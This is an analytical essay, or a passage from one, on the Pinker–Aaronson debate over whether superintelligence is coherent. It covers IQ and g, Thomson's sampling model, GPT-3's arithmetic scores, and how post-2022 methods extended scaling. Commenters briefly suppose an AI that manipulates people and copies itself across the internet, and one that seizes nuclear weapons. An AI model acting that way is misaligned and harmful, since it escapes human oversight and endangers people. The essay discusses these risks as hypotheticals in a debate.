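No model in Zhang's survey, published in September 2026, had rediscovered relativity. A fairer trial will be difficult to arrange because so little old text exists. At Chinchilla's ratio of twenty tokens per parameter, talkie's 260 billion tokens are just enough for its 13 billion parameters. A model of GPT-3's size would need 3.5 trillion tokens, more than thirteen times as many, all written before 1905 for special relativity or before 1911 for the test Hassabis proposed. Researchers could fill the gap with modern writing, but they would have to remove every trace of Einstein's ideas from it.

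## July 2022: whether IQ can be extended beyond humans

Sarah Constantin thought Pinker had already accepted something close to the idea he was attacking. As Aaronson summarised her argument in July, Pinker had publicly defended g, the general factor in IQ tests, as a valid measure of how people differ. It accounts for much of the variation between people on nearly every intelligence test, and it correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Constantin asked why g should stop making sense just above the highest human score. She wanted to extend it well past that score, though not to infinity.

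Pinker had tried to preempt this argument in June, in Aaronson's first post. He distinguished g from the "general intelligence" that he called meaningless, and compared g to horsepower, a useful number that doesn't explain how cars move. Horsepower is an awkward example for him, because James Watt based the unit on the work of a horse, and engineers now use it for engines far stronger than any horse. They can do this because power is work divided by time, which they can measure for one engine without comparing it to any other. It may not be possible to measure IQ without comparing people to each other.

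### Pinker's answer

Pinker replied that g is useful for studying how people differ but "completely irrelevant to AI, AI scaling, and AI safety". Psychologists developed it more than a century ago to describe differences within the fairly narrow human range. It has no theory behind it, and Pinker saw only loose connections between g and any mechanism of thought. He suspected that g reflects the general condition of a person's brain, including its amount of tissue and how fast it carries signals.

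He compared g to the overall score in a pentathlon, or the single rating the magazine Consumer Reports gives a car. Good swimmers may also be better than average at fencing and shooting, and a car with a powerful engine may well have good suspension and a good sound system. The combined score is informative, but it doesn't explain how a body or an engine works, and nobody could use it to design a "superathlete" or a "supervehicle".

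Pinker added that if superintelligence means a very high IQ score, it arrived in the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits or match digits to symbols far better than any person. Early AI programs also beat people at multiple-choice vocabulary questions, analogies and puzzles about continuing a geometric pattern. He argued that none of this helps anyone build a self-driving car or cure cancer. He also said it "makes no sense" to ask for the IQ of GPT-3, DALL-E or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

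### How psychologists calculate g

The calculation starts from the positive manifold, the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, reported it in 1904. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post that defends g, gives figures for the 29 parts of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson test. Every pair of parts correlates positively. The lowest correlation, between a memory test and a visual one, is 0.046, and the highest, between two tests of mathematics, is 0.728. (Zero would mean that one score gives no help in predicting the other, and 1 that it predicts it perfectly.)

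To summarise such scores in one number, psychologists can calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation among the people who took them. Suppose there are ten tests, each pair correlates at 0.3, and the scores on each test have a variance of 1. The calculation then goes like this:

1. The tests are all equally related, so each gets the same weight.
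2. The variance of the plain sum is 10 from the tests themselves, plus 0.3 for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different tests. That makes 37.
3. By convention, the squares of the weights add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√10. The variance of the component is therefore 37/10, or 3.7.
4. The ten tests have a total variance of 10, so the component captures 37% of it.

In one line:

(1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.37

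The other nine components capture 7% each. If the tests were unrelated, each of the ten components would capture 10%, and there would be no reason to single one out.

Real tests usually give a somewhat larger share. *g factor (psychometrics)*, an encyclopedia article, says that g typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a given test. With ten equally related tests, that would require correlations of about 0.33 to 0.44. Psychologists also often use factor analysis, which sets aside the variation unique to each test before looking for what the tests have in common. Both methods use only the scores, so they don't show what happens in anyone's brain.

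### Scores that no person has reached

An IQ score compares one person with others. The average is 100, and 15 points is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight billion people should score roughly 195. An IQ of 300 would be 13.3 standard deviations above average, or about one person in 10^40, so no human population will ever be large enough for anyone to observe what such a person could do.

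Under an older definition, a child's IQ is the age at which an average child would do as well, divided by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A participant in the forum discussion *it's not even clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ human* worked out that a six-year-old with an IQ of 300 would score like an average 18-year-old. But after 18 there would be nobody to compare this person with, so an IQ of 300 might mean about the same as 250 or 10,000.

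Another participant objected that larger brains should keep bringing gains well beyond the human range, since brain volume explains about 10% of the variance in intelligence. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. If the standard deviation of brain volume is a tenth of the average, a brain twice the average size is ten standard deviations above it. Extending the trend would add 3.2 standard deviations of intelligence, or about 47 IQ points. But the calculation assumes that volume causes the difference in intelligence and that the trend among people continues far beyond human brain sizes. Elephants are a reason for caution about that extrapolation. Under Aaronson's July post, one commenter noted that elephants have more neurons than people, and another that they have substantially fewer in the cortex.

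Machines cause a different problem because their abilities need not be correlated as people's are. On the ten tests from before, a program that can only recall digits might score 100 standard deviations above the human average on digit recall, which would take a couple of hundred digits at most, and three below average on each of the other nine. Its total would be 100 − 27, or 73. The standard deviation of the total among people is the square root of 37, about 6.1, so the program would be 12 standard deviations above average and have an IQ of 280.

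This is absurd, which supports Pinker's remark about the 1970s. A high score on a few tests is good evidence of wide ability in a person because people's scores on different tests correlate. Researchers began to look for the same correlation among machines in 2023, and without evidence of it, a machine's high score is weak evidence of wide ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper against placing AI on a single scale, argues that excellent results on an IQ test do not justify assuming broad abilities, and that strange errors do not by themselves rule out outstanding general intelligence.

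Aaronson was less sure that asking for a machine's IQ made no sense. He agreed that psychologists would have to change the test for GPT-3, which could not see pictures, but said a dolphin or a chimpanzee would require even more changes. He still thought it a plausible guess that dolphins would have higher IQs than cows under any reasonable version. Most people would probably agree, but dolphins and cows can be compared on many tasks because both are mammals that have to find their way around, recognise others and learn from experience. Aaronson's answer works less well for AlphaGo, which only plays Go, than for GPT-3, which could at least attempt most questions put into words.

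### One cause or many

Constantin's challenge would be stronger if g were a single thing in the brain, because a machine might then have more of it. But the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without any such thing. In his model, the mind has a great many independent abilities, and each test draws on a random sample of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 abilities and each test uses 300. Any two tests will share about 90 abilities (30% of 300). Their correlation is the shared fraction, 90/300, or 0.3. Ten such tests therefore produce the same table of correlations as before, and the first component again captures 37% of the variance. But no single cause produces this pattern. The chance that any of the 1,000 abilities contributes to all ten tests is below 1%.

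In Thomson's model, a dominant first component appears without a general ability, so nobody can infer a single cause from the component alone. There could still be a single cause, because if one underlying quantity explained 30% of the variance of each test and the rest were unrelated across tests, the tests would also correlate at 0.3 and the first component would also capture 37% of the variance.

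Defenders of g therefore need other evidence. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* replies to the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who had argued that tests correlate because psychologists design them to. The paper lists psychologists who tried to measure separate abilities and found a general factor anyway. In 1938, Louis Thurstone claimed to have found seven independent abilities, but other psychologists soon showed that they correlated. J. P. Guilford, who thought there might be as many as 160 abilities, reported that up to a quarter of the correlations between his tests were indistinguishable from zero. But his subjects were mostly university students, and correlations shrink when the people tested have fairly similar ability. After a correction for this and similar problems, all the correlations were positive.

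The broadest example comes from a study of twins raised apart. The twins and many of their relatives took three sets of tests by different developers, 42 tests in all, and all 861 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. This is good evidence against Shalizi's claim about test design, since the developers could not have designed their tests to correlate with those in the other two sets. But all tests also correlate positively in Thomson's model, so the result is not evidence against it.

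The researchers also calculated g from each set separately and found the three results statistically indistinguishable. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* treats this as a serious problem for Shalizi's preferred theory, in which g is only a sum of whatever abilities a set of tests happens to use, because different tests should then give a different g. They would give the same g, however, if each test sampled at random from the same 1,000 abilities. A test would then correlate at 0.3 with tests in other sets, just as it does with tests in its own. The totals of two sets of ten tests would correlate at 30/37, or 0.81, the same as in a model with a single common cause. The blog post gives about 0.8 as the typical correlation between different IQ tests. After factor analysis removes what is peculiar to each test, the agreement is perfect in both models. The result from the twin study counts only against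 theories in which different sets of tests rely on different groups of abilities.

The blog post also cites evidence beyond test scores, including genetics, brain physiology and reaction times. This evidence makes it hard to dismiss g as a statistical artifact. However, genes or the speed of nerve signals could affect many separate abilities at once, and a correlation with cortical thickness cannot show whether the extra tissue serves one general process or many specific ones.

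Psychologists have not settled what causes g. Richard Haier, who studies intelligence, says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that almost all researchers in the field use g. But they can use it as a summary without agreeing on its cause. Some hold that it corresponds to a physical property of the brain. Others think that abilities strengthen one another during childhood, a theory known as mutualism. For example, a child who reads well can learn more mathematics from a book, so the two abilities come to correlate even if they were unrelated at first. According to process overlap theory, a more recent relative of Thomson's model, tests correlate because many of them rely on the same few processes for controlling attention and holding information in memory.

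### Whether g needs a single cause to go higher

Thomson's model gives a reason to doubt Pinker's assumption that if g only summarizes many mechanisms, it makes no sense to imagine much more of it. A person who was one standard deviation above average on each of the model's 1,000 abilities would have a modest advantage on each, one that about one person in six has on any given ability. But the abilities are independent, so in ordinary people the high and low ones nearly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is only the square root of 1,000, about 32. This person's total would be 1,000, which is almost 32 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 574.

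Nobody will be born with this combination by chance, but millions of people already have each of its parts. The model shows that a mind could be far outside the human range even if intelligence is a collection of mechanisms. Pinker could reply that, in this model, someone would have to build a thousand good mechanisms because there is no single one to enlarge. The figure of 574 also depends on the abilities continuing to add up in the same simple way, which nobody has been able to check.

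A passage from Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas*, which a commenter quoted in the July thread, makes a similar point. An operating system may become very slow when about 35 people use it at once, but a programmer can't fix this by finding the number 35 in memory and changing it to 60. The limit results from many decisions about the hardware and software. Hofstadter thought the limit of about seven items in human short-term memory was similar. If it were a single setting in the genes, he argued, a simple mutation could have raised it long ago. This is a good argument against expecting intelligence to have a single setting, but computers did come to serve far more than 35 users, because engineers improved many parts.

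The size of the differences in ability between people may also reveal little about how much higher ability could go. One argument in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) is that each generation acquires new harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only gradually. People would therefore differ in ability no matter how hard it was to improve on the best human brain.

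If g mainly measures how few things have gone wrong in a brain, it has a natural ceiling, since a brain cannot have fewer than zero faults. Pinker's description of g as probably "a global measure of neural fitness" fits this reading well. But he also mentioned the amount of neural tissue and the speed of transmission as contributors, and neither has an obvious ceiling at the human maximum. A machine could far exceed humans in both. Pinker had not conceded that the same benefits would continue beyond the human range, and studies of differences between people cannot establish that they would.

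*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) takes a more promising approach to the same question. It starts from research on human expertise and intelligence and considers how AI could improve on people. This requires explaining what makes people good at things, which is roughly what Pinker wanted, and the explanation doesn't have to rely on IQ.

### The order in which language models learned mathematics

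Aaronson also cited the progress of language models as evidence. A few years earlier, he wrote, models like GPT had struggled with basic arithmetic. Then they mastered arithmetic but failed at word problems with several steps, such as working out how many apples Tommy has left after he gets five from one friend and gives two each to some others. By July 2022 they had "pretty much mastered" these too, up to high-school level, but could not yet do well at elite competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad.

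People learn mathematics in the same order as the models. Aaronson thought this was just what one would expect if "mathematical ability" was also meaningful outside human brains, and the models had started with very little of it and were gaining more. He asked Pinker whether the match would otherwise be a bizarre coincidence.

Aaronson overstated how far the models had come, at least for GPT-3. Elsewhere in the thread, commenters asked GPT-3 what Jörg, who adds whenever someone asks him to multiply, would answer if asked for two times three. GPT-3 gave Aaronson the correct answer, five, but when another commenter asked it to reason step by step, it answered six, "because that is the answer to two plus three". Aaronson may have been thinking of newer systems such as Google's Minerva, which a commenter mentioned as a step towards proving theorems.

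Davis denied that the order was human at all. He wrote that GPT-3 did "much worse" on problems with two operations on one-digit numbers, such as (1 + 7) × 3, than on single operations with four-digit numbers. A person would find the first kind much easier. Brown and colleagues had published the relevant scores with GPT-3 in 2020. With a set of examples in the prompt, the full model got these results:

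| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.4% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 25.5% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 26.8% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 21.3% |

"Much worse" is an exaggeration, because GPT-3 scored only four to six percentage points lower on the one-digit problems than on four-digit addition and subtraction. With one example in the prompt, the scores were almost equal. With no examples, GPT-3 did better on the one-digit problems, scoring 9.8% compared with 4.0% on four-digit addition and 7.5% on four-digit subtraction.

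Davis's conclusion is sounder than his wording. A child who can add and multiply small numbers will get (1 + 7) × 3 right nearly every time and may well slip on a four-digit sum, whereas GPT-3 scored about the same on both kinds of problem. The table contains a better example than his. GPT-3 scored higher on two-digit multiplication, such as 47 × 38, than on two operations with one-digit numbers, and hardly anyone working in their head would. Its order of difficulty did partly match a person's, since its scores on addition and subtraction fell as the numbers got longer.

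Davis's other example was a neural network that Guillaume Lample and François Charton had trained to do symbolic integration, a part of calculus. It could integrate "nightmarishly complex expressions" if the only symbol was the variable x and the only numbers were pi and whole numbers from −5 to 5. But it had no concept of a definite integral, which is usually the next thing a student learns, or even of a function. This shows that a machine can be very good at one piece of mathematics and lack the basics around it. It is weaker evidence against Aaronson, who was writing about models that learn from text of every kind. Lample and Charton had trained their network only to integrate, so these gaps are not surprising.

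The broad order that Aaronson described also has explanations that don't involve a general mathematical ability. Word problems usually contain arithmetic, so a model that can't add will fail at them for that reason alone. Simple sums are also far more common in the training text than olympiad problems. And researchers pick their next target from a list ranked by human difficulty, so they would notice progress in roughly that order anyway. For computers as a whole, the order was very different, since they did perfect arithmetic for decades before any could understand a simple story.

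Aaronson could accept most of this. If hard problems contain easier ones, people and machines that learn from examples will tend to master them in the same order, and "mathematical ability" is a reasonable name for how far they have got. His argument also implied that olympiad problems would come next, and language models reached gold-medal level in 2025. But Constantin asked about much more than an order of difficulty within mathematics. Even in people, mathematical skill is partly separate from g. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* reports that when the psychologist John Carroll analysed the Woodcock-Johnson tests, g accounted for 59% of the variation they shared, and nine narrower factors for the other 41%.

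### Strength in people, cows and jackhammers

Both Constantin and Pinker had compared intelligence with physical strength, and a commenter called Ilay took the comparison further. Treating strength as one quantity works well among people. Adults are stronger than children, and athletes are stronger than sedentary people. Ilay guessed that one could combine grip strength, muscle mass and so on into a useful score like an IQ. *Hive Mind*, a book on intelligence, describes how this might work for a hundred Army recruits. Some are better at carrying rocks and others at push-ups, but ten athletic events would still give a fair idea of who is stronger overall.

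The score works for reasons specific to human bodies. The Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* lists several. Ageing weakens all of a person's muscles, testosterone makes them all grow, and people who train usually want to be strong all over. Arm and leg muscles are also made of similar tissue and belong to the same body. A reply, *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, questions how far the parallel with intelligence extends. Scores on the mathematics and verbal sections of the SAT, the American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, but both sections use language, and scores on less similar tests may correlate less. The Woodcock-Johnson figures support this, since their lowest correlation is close to zero.

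Ilay continued that the score stops working outside the group it was designed for. He asked whether Paralympic athletes are stronger than unfit people, and whether people are stronger than cows or jackhammers. A jackhammer breaks concrete better than any person but can't lift a suitcase. So far, this supports Pinker, because the jackhammer's score would depend almost entirely on which events the organisers chose, just as the digit program's IQ of 280 depended on including a test of digit recall.

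But Ilay then defined a "superstrong machine" as one that is better than people at all physical tasks. He thought such a machine was physically possible, even though there is no scale on which to rank people, cows and jackhammers. As far as he could tell, every physical task already had a machine that could beat people at it. Nobody had combined all these abilities in one machine because that was much harder and would make little money.

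One can define superintelligence in the same way, task by task and without a common scale, so even if Pinker is right about g, he hasn't shown that such a machine is impossible. His argument removes one reason to expect it, because if machines have no equivalent of g, the fact that a program is far ahead in one subject isn't evidence that it will soon be ahead in the rest.

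## July 2022: what "coherent" was supposed to mean

In the text that Aaronson published in July, Pinker accepted that people could define superintelligence, just as they can define a miracle, a perpetual motion machine or a square circle. He also accepted that they could recognise it if they saw it. He still called the idea incoherent, because being able to define and recognise superintelligence did not make it "coherent in the sense of being physically realizable".

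Aaronson was surprised. He used "coherent" to mean roughly that people could recognise the thing if they saw it, and he had understood Pinker to be denying that. In his usage, a perpetual motion machine is coherent but presumably impossible, while a square circle is not even coherent.

In a clarification that Aaronson quoted in the first comments, Pinker gave "coherent" yet another meaning. He said he had meant that superintelligence "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world" and was, like Superman's powers, a product of unconstrained imagination. He compared Aaronson's standard to that of Potter Stewart, the US Supreme Court judge who said of pornography that he knew it when he saw it. Pinker thought this a poor standard for science, because someone could also claim that they would recognise a square circle by its four equal sides and its points all equally far from the centre.

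### Four meanings

The word was doing at least four jobs, and each calls for different evidence:

- **Free of contradiction:** logic alone can settle this.
- **Recognisable if seen:** people who met the thing would agree on what it was.
- **Physically possible:** the laws of nature allow it.
- **One real phenomenon:** the things that the word covers share a mechanism, and aren't just items on somebody's list.

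The last two are easy to confuse. Weeds, for example, are physically possible and gardeners recognise them, but no common biology separates them from other plants, because a weed is any plant that grows where people don't want it.

Neither man went through his examples in this way, so some of the entries below rest on what he wrote about the others.

| | Free of contradiction | Recognisable if seen | Physically possible | One real phenomenon |
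|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square circle | Both no | Pinker: yes, to mock the test. Aaronson: no | Both no | Both no |
| Perpetual motion machine | Both yes | Both yes | Both no | Both no |
| Superman's powers | Both yes | Both yes | Pinker: one at a time, in separate machines. Aaronson: technology already gives people something like them | Both no |
| Superintelligence | Both yes | Both yes | Pinker: unclear. Aaronson: yes, as far as anyone knows | Pinker: no. Aaronson: perhaps one day |

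Even the claim that a square circle is incoherent depends a little on definitions. If distance means |x| + |y|, the length of a taxi ride along a street grid, then the points at distance 1 from the centre form a square standing on one corner. Aaronson mentioned that an employee might offer this shape to a boss who demanded a square circle by the next morning. He also conceded that one could call the square circle a coherent concept that logic prevents from matching any real thing.

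By the end of the exchange, Aaronson thought they had made some progress, because Pinker now agreed that he would recognise certain things as superintelligence but predicted that they would never exist. They still disagreed about whether a superintelligence is physically possible and whether it would be one thing.

### Room above the human brain

A commenter called Ted tried to work out in what sense Pinker thought superintelligence was impossible. The strongest claim on Ted's list was that no conceivable exchange of text with a machine would count as superintelligent. The weakest was that nobody could build a superintelligence with the training methods and hardware of 2022. Ted thought Pinker had begun near the strongest claim and retreated to a middle one, that the laws of physics and the resources available on Earth make superintelligence impossible.

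Even that would be hard for Pinker to defend. He has long argued for the computational theory of mind, and credits Turing and others with making it possible "to do without spiritualism" in studying thought. If brains are computers, human-level thinking is physically possible with quite modest resources. To rule out superintelligence, he would have to argue that the physical limit on intelligence lies just above the best human brains.

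Aaronson asked why the limit should be there. He said evolution restricted the size of the brain because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and because people have to move around and have little energy to spare. Evolution also didn't optimise the brain for algebraic number theory, which had no survival value for early humans. He later added the speed of synapses to these restrictions, none of which applies to a machine.

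Commenters' figures illustrate how loose the energy restriction is for a computer. James Cross put the brain's consumption at 20 watts. Another commenter estimated that GPT-3 used about 3 kilowatts to generate text, 150 times as much, and a company can supply far more power than that.

But more room doesn't guarantee more intelligence. Cross also pointed out that Einstein's brain was smaller than average, though some of its structures were larger, and that Neanderthals apparently had bigger brains than modern people. Another commenter suspected that the requirements might rise so steeply that people would soon need "a cranium the size of a planet" for any further gain. Aaronson's argument gives a good reason to doubt that humans are at the physical maximum, but it doesn't show how to build something better.

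Some tasks also have their own ceiling. A commenter called Ilio pointed out that nobody can be superintelligent at tic-tac-toe, because the game is too simple. He suspected that Go was similar, since AlphaZero mostly plays the moves the best human players would. Another commenter, F3et, replied that top professionals now lose consistently to programs even with a two-stone head start, which no one had imagined. People had studied Go for about 2,500 years, so these losses are decent evidence that long human effort can stop well short of the ceiling. But Go is only one game, with fixed rules and unlimited opportunities to practice.

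### Superman and the general-purpose computer

Pinker used Superman to question whether superintelligence would be one phenomenon. He argued that we can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision, super-speed and so on, and would recognize Superman if we met him, without there being an advanced physiology called "superpower". Steroids do increase athletes' speed and strength, but it doesn't follow that taking more and more of them would give athletes superpowers. Machines already fly and detect X-rays, but they use a different technology for each. Pinker expected that nobody would ever meet Superman, who is "defined by human imagination, not by an understanding of how things work".

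The analogy explains Pinker's position well but does little to support it. Engineers know how aeroplanes and X-ray machines work, so they know the two have almost nothing in common. Nobody in 2022 understood planning, writing or mathematical insight well enough to say the same of them. A commenter, Sandro, also objected to the comparison with steroids, because doctors know the body limits what steroids can do, whereas researchers had not yet run into a clear limit for machine learning.

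The same mixture of claims appears in an earlier version of the dispute. The writer Kevin Kelly argued on his website, The Technium, that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He also wrote that the assumptions behind superhuman AI might come true, but that no evidence supported them yet. These claims conflict, because a phrase without meaning can't come true. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, which predicts that machines will eventually overtake people, found his case unconvincing.

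Aaronson replied to Pinker that nuclear bombs and digital computers also corresponded to no actual phenomenon when people first imagined them. This addressed the word "actual" in Pinker's sentence. Pinker had also written "single", which Aaronson addressed with a nineteenth-century sceptic of the computer who doubted that the same "superpower" could enable so many different uses.

The sceptic would have been wrong because a computer can handle letters, music and calendars in the same way, as symbols that it changes according to rules. In 1936, Turing described a machine that reads its instructions from the same tape as its data, and proved that it could carry out any procedure that any other such machine could. Very different uses can therefore share a mechanism, so Pinker can't infer from the variety of intellectual tasks that no common mechanism exists.

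Aaronson can't infer that one does exist, either. He picked a case in which the bundle held together, which it didn't for Superman's powers. He admitted that people have sometimes imagined too freely and at other times not nearly freely enough.

Part of the analogy transfers directly. If thinking is computation, one general-purpose computer can run every program for thinking, so a superintelligence wouldn't need a separate machine for each ability. But someone still has to write each program, so the equivalent of Turing's discovery for intelligence would be a single learning method that produces the programs.

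Aaronson had a small piece of evidence for this. GPT's designers had not planned for it to write code, but it turned out to be good at writing simple programs in any language they asked for, because its training text contained many programs. Keenan, the commenter he was answering, found this interesting but noted that writing text and writing code overlap quite a bit. Keenan thought it would be more impressive if the same training also helped with something that has little to do with text.

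### Nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners

Pinker also made an economic argument. He agreed that it is foolish to declare what a technology will never do, but thought it equally foolish to extrapolate from imagination and ignore "the constraints, costs, and benefits". His example was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which he said people in the 1960s had predicted. It is physically possible, but nobody has made one because it would be extremely difficult and hardly worth the trouble.

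Pinker thought that surpassing people at "everything" would be far harder. Driving had already proved harder to automate than he expected, and he asked readers to multiply that difficulty by all the other tasks. He argued that the methods behind the recent successes would be useless for many of them. For example, nobody can cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures. As in June, he doubted that anyone had a reason to copy a whole human being, including goals such as becoming notorious or vindicating a pet idea.

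This shows that physical possibility is not enough to support a forecast. It also suggests that Pinker no longer needed to call superintelligence physically impossible, since he compared it to something possible that nobody wants.

The comparison is weak on the benefits, however. A vacuum cleaner gets cheap power from a socket, so a reactor adds nothing useful. Skilled thinking is scarce and expensive, so people would buy a machine that supplied it. Pinker is probably right that few buyers would want a machine with a person's vanity and pet ideas, but Aaronson's superintelligence doesn't need those traits to design a better battery, for example.

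On costs, Pinker's multiplication assumes that engineers have to start again for each task. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and a machine for any one of them costs one unit to develop from scratch. If a share s of that work is common to all the tasks, engineers have to do it only once, and the total cost is

s + 1,000 × (1 − s)

| Share of the work in common | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
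| One half | 500.5 |
| 99% | 11 |

The economic argument is therefore very strong if intelligence is a list of separate gadgets, but quite weak if nearly all the work carries over from one ability to the next. Pinker has to assume that superintelligence is such a list to get the high price, so the argument can't be independent evidence that it is one.

Aaronson thought much of the disagreement was about timescale. His sceptic might also have warned that even one of the computer's future uses would be terribly hard to achieve. That would have been sound practical advice to designers starting a century of work, but a bad philosophical argument that the eventual device was incoherent. Aaronson asked Pinker whether he was predicting that superintelligence would take thousands of years. Pinker gave no date in the replies Aaronson quoted.

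### Whether coherence matters

Aryeh Englander, another commenter, had long been puzzled about why any of this was relevant. He described an AI system at least as good as the best people at long-term planning, scientific research, engineering and manipulating others. It could also copy itself millions of times over the internet, work much faster than people or have some other advantage. He thought such a system would justify the fears of AI safety researchers even if "AGI" was an incoherent concept.

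Aaronson answered that Pinker was certainly telling these researchers not to worry, not just correcting their vocabulary. He couldn't see how the meaning of a word could show that they shouldn't worry. He thought even a 20% chance that AI would come to outperform people in nearly all domains would more than justify thinking about it.

Pinker could reply that each item on Englander's list is also a bundle of skills. Scientific research alone includes choosing a question, designing apparatus, noticing an odd result and persuading colleagues. He could add that the list describes a dangerous outcome without giving a reason to expect it. This is a reasonable reply about how likely such a system is, but it doesn't show that the idea is incoherent.

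A commenter called Brian J defended Pinker with a different argument. He imagined a machine that beats people at accounting, poetry, Go, driving, small talk and everything else they do with their brains. He asked whether this would be just a long list of abilities, or whether they had something in common that would become qualitatively different if engineers increased it, a sort of "machine demigod".

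Aaronson told him to extend the list to every intellectual task on which anyone has ever judged a human being, even if it ran to thousands of pages. Machines would outperform people at all of them and would quickly learn any new task someone invented. Aaronson offered to ban the words "superintelligent" and "AGI" and call this "zafflegak" instead. Whatever it was called, it would remove any remaining need for human intellectual effort. Brian J agreed that it would be momentous, even if the abilities were spread over many separate machines.

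Aaronson's description combines doing every task on the list with quickly learning any new one. A thousand narrow systems could cover the list without having anything in common, and they would be enough to transform human life. Quickly learning any new task, however, requires a method that works across tasks, which is the common thread Brian J was asking about.

Elsewhere in the thread, he didn't insist on generality either. When Dan Staley asked for a practical test of superintelligence, Aaronson half-jokingly proposed seven tasks, any three of which would be enough to pass. The seven included finding the true quantum theory of gravity and predicting the next year's major political and financial events. Since three of them were famous unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, a program that could only prove theorems might pass.

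Elena Yudovina doubted that narrow systems would be easy to combine. If one system simulated Einstein and another simulated Machiavelli, something would still have to decide which one to use in a given situation, and academic life often mixes physics with politics. Aaronson called this an excellent question, but he expected machines to be easier to combine than people because they don't have separate bodies and interests unless someone gives them some. He thought a hybrid of GPT and DALL-E was only a matter of time. That hybrid would combine only two skills, and Yudovina's problem gets harder as the number of skills grows.

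A system's breadth also affects which dangers people should prepare for. Staley distinguished an AI with ordinary human abilities and a few superhuman ones from an AI that matches the best people at everything. He thought the narrower one was unlikely to take over the world but could still do harm, for example if it was biased and someone used it to judge whether people in videos were acting suspiciously. He was much more worried that the broader one might seize nuclear weapons.

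Pinker's question remains useful here even to someone who accepts everything Englander and Aaronson said. If abilities share a mechanism, the last tasks on the list may take little time and few resources. If they don't, people have to test and forecast each ability separately. Brian J made a related point about engineering, that misunderstanding what the tasks involve would make the list much harder to complete.

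In New Savanna's *Which comes first, AGI or new systems of thought?* (2022), Bill Benzon likewise grants that intellectual superpowers are a coherent concept, but complains that nobody has much idea how they would work "beyond MORE COMPUTE!" He finds Marcus's long-running dispute with the AI researcher Yann LeCun more concrete because it is about whether neural networks also need symbolic systems, which researchers can test by building AI systems with and without symbolic components.

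Nolan, who took Pinker's side, described how AI might eventually complete the list. He expected a small number of AIs that could coordinate and were together more general than people at every problem people care about. He wrote that they would be "an incrementally developed kludge of enormous proportion", rather than the result of a neat algorithm or a sudden leap.

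## 2022 to 2026: how much of the progress came from scale

In June 2022, Pinker contrasted making models larger with adding other mechanisms, such as a knowledge database. Aaronson expected several more years of models "further scaled and tweaked". AI companies have since done all of this, so people on both sides can point to something they recommended.

The answer also depends on whether "scale" means only larger training runs for predicting text, now called pretraining, or includes methods later added to the term. Under the wider meaning, any new method counts as "scaling" once a company spends enough on it, which makes the claim that scaling worked almost impossible to refute. Pinker and Marcus were arguing against the narrower claim.

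### What the companies added to GPT-3

Larger pretraining came first. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with nearly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3. This was scaling as the term was used in 2022, but OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or design, so outsiders can't rule out that other improvements contributed to the progress.

Training on human feedback had begun before the debate, and OpenAI had already used it on the model that Alexander retested in June 2022. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. They then rank several of the model's own answers to the same request, and a second network learns to predict the rankings. Finally, the model writes many more answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that the second network scores highly. In OpenAI's tests,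 people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Size can't explain that result. But the method changes the network's training signal and not its design, so it isn't a separate mechanism of the kind Pinker described either.

For some tasks, a computer can judge the model's answers, for example by comparing them with the known answer to a mathematics problem or by running tests on a program. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times and writes out its working, without anyone having to show it how to solve the problem. The computer checks the final answers, and training makes the working that led to correct ones more likely.

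The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had applied this method alone to a model that had finished pretraining. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When DeepSeek did much the same with a smaller model of 32 billion parameters, accuracy reached only 47%. So the method was new, but it worked better on a stronger pretrained model.

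OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before it answers. On AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising with the computation spent both on reinforcement learning and on each answer. Supporters of scaling therefore had two more quantities to increase. They could not have usefully increased either in 2022, because GPT-3 had not learned to check its work or abandon a bad approach. However, scores typically level off as models get more time to think, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

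The last change is outside the network, in the harness, which is the software that sends a model prompts, carries out the actions it requests and determines what it sees next. A harness can let the model search the web, run a program or keep notes. Of the changes, this is the closest to what Pinker had in mind, since a search engine gives access to a store of knowledge and a Python interpreter follows exact rules, so it won't get a four-digit sum wrong, as GPT-3 usually did. Still, the trained network decides when to search and writes the programs, so a better model can do more with the same tools.

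The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka divides up the work similarly. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), he writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, goes further. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes the other methods as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

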